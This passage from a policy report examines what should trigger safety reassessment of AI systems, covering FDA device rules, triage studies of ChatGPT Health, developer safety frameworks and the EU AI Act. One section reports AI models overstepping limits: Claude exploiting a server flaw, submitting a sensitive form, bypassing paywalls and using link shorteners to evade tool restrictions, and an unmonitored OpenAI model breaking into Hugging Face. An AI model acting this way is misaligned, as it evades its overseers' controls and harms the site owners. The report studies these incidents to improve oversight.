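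A device regulator would ask for that evidence. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical AI therapy device for adults with depression, and the agency asked whether the members' advice would change if the patients were 21 or younger. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the members saw substantially greater risk for these patients, because young people's brains are still developing, their maturity varies widely and too much screen time can harm them. The members wanted large, well-controlled trials in young people and continuous oversight by a clinician. They were very uncomfortable with any version that a young person could use without a clinician.

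FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the device might need different functions for different stages of development. Evidence from adults would therefore carry over even less well than evidence from newborns did when the ventilator's maker extended the unchanged machine to adults.

The committee also saw a downside to excluding young people. Many cannot get care, and a device could give them ways to cope when stigma or their parents' objections keep them from seeing a therapist. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the meeting that children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy until it has proved safe and effective in adults. That rule is reasonable for a product that claims to treat depression, but it is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that teenagers already use for homework.

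### Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for a new purpose. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and fitness apps, and states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI first released the new product to a small group of early users.

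OpenAI had worked over two years with more than 260 physicians, who had commented on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. It evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. Its main new safeguard was to isolate Health, with separate memory and storage, so that information from it could not pass into a user's other chats.

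OpenAI removed much of that isolation six months later. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the dedicated space. When the company opened the product to US adults on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. ChatGPT asks each time by default, but users can choose to always allow access. By then, more than 300 million people were asking health questions each week.

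OpenAI did test this large deployment change. Physicians tried the product with connected data before release, and security testers ran exercises aimed at that data. Extra safeguards check whether an action in another plug-in, such as sending a training plan to a friend, would disclose health information that the user did not ask to share. But the launch announcement included no results from the security exercises, and neither announcement included a rate for missed emergencies. The models had also changed since January, so a better score in July would not show whether the new arrangement was safer.

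Soon after the first launch, outside researchers tested how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short patient cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health chose one of four urgency levels for each, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. For cases that physicians had classed as clear emergencies, it chose a less urgent level in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

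That figure comes from only four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, the product made no such error in 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that depend on how a condition is developing.

The study's results on suicide are more relevant to reassessment. ChatGPT displays a banner with a crisis line when it detects a risk of suicide. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The new product encourages people to connect this kind of information. A safeguard that worked in an ordinary chat could therefore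 fail in the health product even if the model's medical knowledge is sound.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenged the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the original cases, without the 16 variations, on six other models and changed the form of the question and answer.

| Format, on the same four emergency cases | Rated less urgent than an emergency |
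|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a forced choice of letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, with a free-text answer | 50% |
| Patient-style message, with a forced choice of letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as an error recommended same-day care, which the four-level scale counts as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Many also advised urgent care if certain signs appeared. These answers are better than the score suggests, although same-day care could still be too slow for someone struggling to breathe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their work casts doubt on 52% as a general rate but does not affect the finding about the crisis banner.

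OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) has since described a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Search Engine Journal reported that the share of health answers OpenAI's monitors flagged for possible factual problems fell 71% over two months. A relative fall doesn't show how many faulty answers remain among 300 million users.

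Users may not be able to spot the faulty answers themselves. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underrated a psychiatric emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time.

### What a general-purpose chatbot is for

The device rule compares a new use with the uses the FDA has already cleared. A general-purpose model has no list of cleared uses, so a developer applying the rule could instead compare the new use with the purposes it has stated, those it could reasonably foresee, or those it observes in its logs. Emotional support is a good test of all three options, because many people use chatbots for it and the makers of general-purpose chatbots do not sell them as therapy.

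| Substitute | Would emotional support trigger a reassessment? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uses | Only once the maker promotes or endorses it | The maker chooses the words |
| Reasonably foreseeable uses | Yes, before launch | Almost any use of a general model is foreseeable |
| Uses observed in logs | Yes, once enough people do it | People may come to harm first |

**Stated uses** are the easiest trigger to check. They would have prompted a reassessment for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI announced it as a product for a named purpose. They work badly for emotional support. OpenAI wrote in an October 2025 post about safety that ChatGPT can provide a "supportive space" for people to process their feelings, but this use was common long before then. A company could also avoid the trigger by never mentioning a use it knows about.

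Companies that do sell emotional support can also choose how to describe it. At the FDA meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI described the company's app, Ash, as a low-risk wellness product that existing guidance already covers. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect that the boundary between wellness and treatment is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

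Testing for foreseeable uses solves the problem of timing, because developers can do it before release. Anyone who releases a free conversational product that is available at night can predict that lonely and distressed people will talk to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly argue that people will bring health emergencies to a chatbot whatever its designers intended. But developers can also foresee people using the product for legal advice, dating, tax returns and thousands of other purposes. This list is too long to guide testing unless developers have some way to rank the uses by likely harm and number of users.

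Two students have argued that US law already covers some of these uses. Their *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle the intended use of ChatGPT Health, since the FDA may also consider its design and how people actually use it. OpenAI knows that people seek diagnoses, so if it builds nothing to stop them, the argument goes, that omission is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

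This argument is right that the FDA's definition of intended use extends beyond claims, but its second half is weaker. A maker's knowledge of a use is not enough to establish intent, and treating every missing barrier as intent would make search engines and most chatbots medical devices. The feature for connecting medical records is better evidence of intent, because OpenAI deliberately added it for health.

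**Observed uses** give developers data in place of guesses. OpenAI learned from its logs the extent of users' emotional reliance, which led to new standard tests, and also that people ignored the boundary around its health product. A developer that reassessed only uses involving at least 1% of users would miss all three of OpenAI's mental health categories, which fall far below that share. A threshold of 100,000 people a week would catch them all. It is therefore safer to base the threshold on the number of people than on their share of users, and the number should be lower for uses that can lead to death.

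Searching logs of private conversations for signs of mental illness also intrudes on users' privacy, and the result depends on a detector that the developer controls. Logs also come too late to protect the first users. Tests before launch are better based on foreseeable uses, provided the developer ranks them, and logs can later correct the ranking. Stated uses add least for a general-purpose chatbot, but a new claim that the product suits a task still matters because it can attract people who would not otherwise have trusted the product with that task.

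### How the FDA treats these products

The FDA reviews software that a company offers as a treatment for depression, but it has mostly not reviewed general-purpose chatbots. Ami Bhatt, the chair of its advisory committee, opened the meeting on 6 November 2025 by limiting the discussion to devices intended for mental health conditions and excluding broadly available AI tools. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

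The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a clinician would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA then asked about three ways the manufacturer might widen the chatbot's indications.

| Proposed change | Does the device's function change? | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sell it over the counter to people already diagnosed with depression | No | Mild cases only, evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable check of the diagnosis and long-term safety data |
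| Let it diagnose and treat depression without a clinician | Yes | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proven ways to rule out other illnesses and extensive randomised trials |
| Let it diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness | Yes | A very high standard of evidence, several layers of assessment and long-term research |

The members considered all three significantly riskier than the prescription version. The over-the-counter case most closely matches the device principle, because the same chatbot would treat the same illness. But it would lose the clinician, who confirms the diagnosis, checks for other causes and knows what to do if the patient gets worse. A general-purpose chatbot used for emotional support also lacks that clinician, and people can use it without a diagnosis.

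Nicholas Jacobson, who led a randomised trial of an AI therapist called Therabot, warned the committee against approving such tools one diagnosis at a time. Patients often have several conditions, and many already use unregulated models. A demanding review could keep purpose-built devices off the market while people keep using unreviewed chatbots.

On January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised two guidance documents. One covers low-risk wellness products and the other covers software that supports clinical decisions (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health*, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* interprets the changes as relaxing restrictions.

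Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, was blunter in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. If a product such as ChatGPT or Google is only providing information, he said, "we're not going to outrun that lion." The agency would still guard against major safety concerns, and a company that claimed its product was medical grade would lose the exemption. In practice, this makes the uses a company states for its product the main trigger for FDA review. A start-up needs the FDA's permission to sell a depression chatbot to 10,000 patients, but a general chatbot doesn't need it even when more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning while using it.

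The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 proposes a broader view of risk, based on two scales that Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first covers what the software does, from giving information without directing the user to acting entirely on its own. The second covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An unchanged model would therefore become riskier if its maker let it act instead of advise. A chatbot that only listens would rank low on the first scale, but a mistake with a suicidal user would rank at the top of the second.

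The FDA would evaluate the finished product that people use rather than the underlying model, so the same model could need a separate evaluation in each medical product. But according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not specify which generative AI functions count as devices. This is the most important question for general-purpose chatbots.

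The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would help catch rare failures, which only appear at scale, but it would expose the first users to them. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this approach before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. GAO found that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026.

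## What AI developers' safety frameworks count as a reason to reassess

The FDA mostly leaves general-purpose chatbots alone, but the companies that build them have written their own rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework for advanced AI in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks describe the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, the level at which each becomes dangerous, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level.

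OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is the company's own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

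A company can decide when to reassess a model by looking at training compute (the amount of computation used to train it), elapsed time, measured capability or the conditions of deployment. The four texts combine these differently.

| Framework | Training compute | Elapsed time | Measured capability | Deployment conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not used | No fixed interval | New frontier models, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Significant changes that make an earlier report inapplicable |
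| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Helps decide which models are covered | A check every six months, with exceptions | Material changes through further training | Use or integrations that materially increase risk |
| Google | Not a trigger by itself | No fixed interval | Material gains, checked after training runs | Mainly considered when judging the remaining risk |
| Anthropic | Not used in the risk thresholds | Risk reports every three to six months | Several thresholds | One threshold depends on reliance and access |

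All four frameworks address very severe harm. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A deleted inbox falls far below both thresholds, as does most of what could go wrong with ChatGPT Health, which gave the model a new purpose without making it more able to help with a weapon. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other policies and tests.

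### Compute and the calendar

Compute is a convenient trigger because a company knows how much it has used before it runs any tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, called for a new assessment when a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Training compute cannot grow while the weights stay fixed, so only the six-month rule could apply to an unchanged model.

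That interval was originally three months. The policy's history page describes a 2024 compliance review in which Anthropic acknowledged finishing one round of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company had used the extra days to improve its elicitation and got better results, so it doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from all its deployed models together. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), these reports come out every three to six months, while system cards accompany each new model. Scheduled reviews suit gradual changes, such as a growing memory or a slow rise in the number of users, because they happen even if nobody notices the change. However, a product launched the day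 after a report could run for months before the next one, although the policy also provides for updates on individual models between reports.

OpenAI's calendar rule has wider gaps. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
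- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception doesn't suit deployment changes well. A model that has gained a browser, a memory and ten times as many users may have the same absolute capabilities as before, so the six-month check would miss it. OpenAI would then have to catch the change under its separate rule on use and integrations.

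### Measured capability

Google relies most heavily on measured capability. It runs what it calls a critical capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

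Google compares each new version of a model with the last version that went through a full assessment. It does this after post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. It considers the new version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may add shortened versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Because the comparison is with the last fully assessed version, a series of small improvements counts together. FDA rules likewise make manufacturers compare a changed device with the last cleared version. But Google makes its checks when a training run ends, so a deployment change, which involves no training run, does not trigger them.

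Google considers deployment at a later stage of its process. If a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, Google accepts the risk of deploying it, because the model should lack the capabilities needed for severe harm. If a model has reached a level for misuse, Google considers the scope of the deployment, the strength of the safeguards, what other companies' models can do and how often similar harm has happened. A wider release therefore matters most for a model that has already reached such a level.

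A footnote to Google's framework makes a change in audience a possible trigger for assessment. The company may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. If it later released the same model to the public, the exemption would no longer apply, and the model would need its first full assessment.

OpenAI's capability thresholds are harder to separate from deployment, because some of them mention tools. A model reaches the Critical level in biology if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" that let it make a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. Under the second condition, a new kind of laboratory robot could in principle move an unchanged model up to Critical. OpenAI would not have to connect the robot, because the definition requires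 only that the model can be connected.

### Deployment conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the closest counterpart to the device rule. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. The third of its four examples is a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable", such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features.

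A deployment change can invalidate either the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report while the other still applies. The Capabilities Report contains the results of the dangerous-capability tests. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen in a given deployment, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. Suppose OpenAI let a model with High biology capability order laboratory supplies online. The Capabilities Report might still apply, because OpenAI's biology evaluations already test how well a system can use tools to order materials. The Safeguards Report might not apply if it assumed that a person placed every order.

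OpenAI's rule, like the FDA's, depends on words such as "significant" and "reasonably". The FDA has published dozens of worked examples to explain its wording, while OpenAI gives three. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI publishes results for major deployments, so outsiders may never hear of a change the company judged too small to count.

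The Frontier Governance Framework has a similar rule for models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. That could be further training, a serious incident, or a use or integration in OpenAI's own systems. The company also runs lighter tests when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed, and can use the results to decide whether to do a full update.

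OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk might no longer hold. This resembles the Ariane inquiry's recommendation to write down every assumption and check it against the equipment's use. If a chat model's record included the assumption that the model could not send messages or spend money, a product team that wanted to add either ability would know to ask for a review first.

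Anthropic's policy treats how heavily people rely on a model as part of the danger. One row of its table, under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be moderately capable of autonomous action and subterfuge, enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raised the odds of a later catastrophe. A company could cross this threshold without any new training, by giving a capable model more access and letting staff rely on it more.

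Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model may help train its successors and gather the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore assesses internal and external use separately. It judges that, for the kinds of misalignment it considers, catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. But the threshold sets no numerical limit on reliance or access, and Anthropic itself decides when it has reached the threshold.

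### The case for testing once with the strongest scaffold

A developer could avoid many reassessments by testing the full extent of each model's capabilities before its first release. Under OpenAI's framework, testers measure capability using the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the company plans to release the weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning. Google likewise tries to test with the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use in systems built on the model.

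The developer tests the model for a dangerous capability in its strongest scaffold. If no scaffold that anyone builds later gets a higher score from the same model, then a score below the threshold in the first test means a score below it in every later product that uses the model. The FDA accepted the same reasoning for the biliary stents, where tests of the smallest and largest diameters covered any size in between.

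The argument for relying on one careful test is strong for products that many people can reach through a programming interface. Customers can build their own scaffolds from the first day, so a tool that the developer adds to its own product a month later may give an attacker nothing new. A single test also concentrates the developer's effort. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month deadline supports this approach, and OpenAI had a similar reason to save effort, because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

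The assumption that nobody will find a better scaffold is weak, and OpenAI does not make it. Both of its frameworks treat the result of a one-time capability test as a "lower bound" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. The Preparedness Framework commits the company to watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but it sets no date or size of improvement that would require reassessment.

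A developer can allow for later gains by leaving a margin below the threshold T. If the best later scaffold could raise the score by at most *g*, the first result is enough as long as C(m, s\*) + g < T. Google's alert thresholds leave such a margin and are intended to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google can lower them or test more often if progress speeds up.

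Estimating *g* is difficult. Anthropic's earlier policy included a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company's 2024 review found that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 35.6 points on CORE-Bench from a change of scaffold, so there is little reason to think that estimating *g* has become easy.

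It is also hard to know whether a test was at full strength. The same review found that some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic believed the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Still, an omission like this is riskier for a company that relies on one test for every later product than for one that tests again.

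The assumption is most plausible for AI research. Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort than it does into using its models for machine-learning research, so it can look at how much its own research has sped up as well as at test scores. A developer doesn't have this advantage in biology or cybercrime, where the people trying hardest to misuse a model work elsewhere and don't report their results.

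### What a full-strength test leaves out

Even a perfect capability test would give little information about safeguards. OpenAI deliberately runs its test on a version of the model that rarely refuses, so a high score shows what the safeguards have to prevent, but not whether they can prevent it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) predicted that safety would increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards.

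Several of the safeguard claims that OpenAI lists are about a deployment, so a new use or tool can undermine them without changing the model's capability score. One is that the model cannot cause harm because it lacks the necessary output channels or permissions. A new tool can make that false. Another is that the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. A company can support that claim by checking a few hundred customers, but it cannot do the same for a billion users. A third is that monitors will catch malicious users in time, but a monitor designed for short chats may do worse on tasks that last a week.

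OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, and thinks most deployments will need few new ones and little extra stress-testing. Its system blocked high-risk cyber activity about as often in dots as in Codex, which is consistent with this. But ChatGPT Health's crisis banner stopped appearing once a test case included normal laboratory results, so it isn't safe to assume that a safeguard will transfer.

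A capability test also gives little information about propensity. In October 2026 Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action that Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
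- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, and Anthropic considered them much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. They still show the limits of capability tests. Testing whether Claude can use a link shortener would be pointless, since nobody would be surprised that it can. Anthropic needed to know whether Claude would use one to evade a restriction, and it could only find out by giving the model a restricted tool and watching what it did.

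Developers can therefore reasonably avoid repeating capability tests if the model scored well below the threshold in an initial full-strength test. That result doesn't justify skipping tests of safeguards or behaviour when a product gains new tools or users.

### How the triggers have worked in practice

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, looks at first like a case of new tools raising a model's risk level. It could browse the web, run code and use connected accounts. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI published a full system card, with new tests of dangerous capabilities and prompt injection, and activated the safeguards its framework requires at the High level.

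But ChatGPT agent also had newly trained weights. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, so the launch needed an assessment whether or not the tools mattered. OpenAI assessed the new agent as a whole, but this does not show what the company would have done if it had given the same tools to an old model.

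OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a better test of the deployment trigger. OpenAI launched it in May 2025 on codex-1, a version of its o3 model trained for software engineering. At first the agent had no internet access while it worked on a task. In June OpenAI let users turn on internet access, without launching a new model, and covered the change in an addendum to the existing system card.

Internet access exposed the agent to prompt injection and meant it could leak a company's code or passwords, so OpenAI turned access off by default and let users limit the agent to chosen websites and types of request. These risks are serious for a business but well below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. A company that reassessed only when such a framework required it could have added internet access without publishing anything.

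OpenAI went further in September 2026 with dots, which run on Astra's unchanged weights. It kept the capability levels but added new tests to the existing system card. This is close to what one would expect from the third example in the Preparedness Framework, except that the new tests mostly concerned behaviour and safeguards rather than the capability thresholds the framework is built around.

Google faced a similar change in November 2026, when Gemini gained the ability to control Mac computers. Control of a user's desktop is a new affordance, regardless of which model is used. Under Google's framework, however, this access alone would not require a new critical capability assessment. The model would also need meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. Google could argue that its earlier tests already included this kind of scaffolding. That would reasonably address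 dangerous capabilities, but not how Gemini behaves with access to a user's own files and accounts.

A company can also deploy a model internally before launch. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. The explanation from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that the company uses only internally, but the incident happened while the company was still testing the model.

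OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had monitored mainly the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, not every run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools.

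The new rule depends on both a model's capability and its affordances, so it exempts a weak model with tools and a strong model without them. This fits the payment example better than a rule based on either factor alone, because the loss in that example also required both. Monitoring takes considerable computing power, roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models. A company that monitored every model would use much of that power on systems that could do little damage.

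The capability trigger led OpenAI to act quickly on Astra itself, before it had confirmed the capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of evaluations. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor the model in all its agentic uses. By 1 September it had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

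OpenAI had also not prepared its framework for this. In the 2025 version, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and called for a halt to further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". It released Astra in September and described the safeguards in separate announcements and the system card.

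As of early December 2026, version 2 still appears to be the latest published Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes work on a framework for structured safety arguments. The company believes developers should have to produce these arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would move some reviews earlier, to the training stage, but it would not help with a model that has finished training and is about to get a new tool, so the April 2025 wording on deployment conditions remains OpenAI's main voluntary rule for that case.

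## What the law counts as a reason to reassess

Developers wrote the triggers in their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. Lawmakers and regulators in the EU, the UK, California and New York have added others. These rules differ in who must act and in whether a change is judged against an earlier safety assessment, the developer's reasons for accepting a risk, or a definition the developer chose.

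### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside checks under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking students or running critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

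Under the Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Like the US device rule, the definition has separate tests for safety and purpose, and a company can meet the purpose test without changing the model's weights. But the Act ties intended purpose to the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, while the FDA can also consider other evidence, such as how a company distributes its product.

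CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several examples. CERRE is a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, which both supported or contributed to the series and would benefit from a narrow reading of the rule. In the main example, a retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Later change | New training? | Substantial modification? |
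|---|---|---|
| Also assess existing staff for promotion, using attendance records and video analysis | Not necessarily | Likely, if unplanned |
| Rank applicants for every job the company advertises | No | Unclear |
| Change how much each criterion counts and lower the shortlist cut-off | No | Unclear |
| Retrain each year on recent applications | Yes | Unclear; may be routine |
| Replace the underlying general-purpose model | Yes, a new model | Depends on what the vendor planned |

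Using the tool for every advertised job is the change most like a new patient population. CERRE considers such cases ambiguous because the tool is still used for recruitment, a single purpose on the Act's list. However, the vendor assessed it against a profile for entry-level retail work, and a ranking that works for shop assistants may work poorly for accountants. If the assessment specified entry-level retail jobs, the wider use should count as a new intended purpose.

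CERRE also describes a hospital where several AI systems pass results to one another. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan agreed in advance, the alarm system may perform worse although it hasn't changed, because a given score no longer means what it did in testing. The Ariane 5 guidance unit failed for much the same reason. The Act's definition covers a change to an AI system, so it is unclear whether anyone would have to reassess the alarm system.

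A provider that makes a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law, the provider does not have to repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

Providers can avoid the new assessment if they planned the change and covered it in the first one. The Act makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. CERRE points out that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. The FDA has to authorise a device maker's plan for future changes, but for most purposes on the AI Act's list the provider carries out the assessment itself. A vendor could therefore plan for a long list of future tools, but it would have to assess them at the start, and a later change beyond the limits of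 that assessment could still be a substantial modification.

Small updates can also add up to a substantial change. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether they have, and notes that this would cost companies more. The FDA's method of comparing each change with the last cleared version would be simpler. Regulators could use it without new legislation because the Act's definition already refers to the initial assessment.

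None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk rules for the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

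The law is less clear about a company that keeps the design but sells the tool for a new purpose. The exemption refers only to changes in design, but recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which includes a change of purpose. Counting a new purpose as a significant change fits the Act better, since otherwise a company could move an old, unassessed tool from one high-risk purpose to another and keep the exemption.

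### General-purpose assistants and agents

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so its provider never carries out a conformity assessment. CERRE identifies this as a basic problem for general-purpose systems, because they have no assessed purpose to compare a new use with.

The Act has a separate rule for a system that becomes high-risk when someone changes its purpose. If a company builds a tool on a chatbot to filter job applicants, the new purpose brings the tool under the high-risk rules, and the company becomes responsible for it as its provider. The law is less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it to summarise and compare CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose could turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems.

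Agents make the problem worse. If the provider adds tools and planning to its chat system, and a customer connects it to software used across the company, the agent might then rank job candidates as one step in a larger task, although nobody had chosen it for recruitment. CERRE considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this case because the rule assumes that a person decides on the new purpose.

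The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would settle some of these cases. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox adds in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* that the draft extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

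This approach would address the main weakness of relying on stated uses, by making it harder for a company to avoid review through careful wording. It could also cover too many systems, because almost every general assistant is marketed as useful for almost everything. The text is still a draft, and it concerns which systems are high-risk, not which later changes are substantial. CERRE expected the Commission to issue separate guidance on modifications.

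### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

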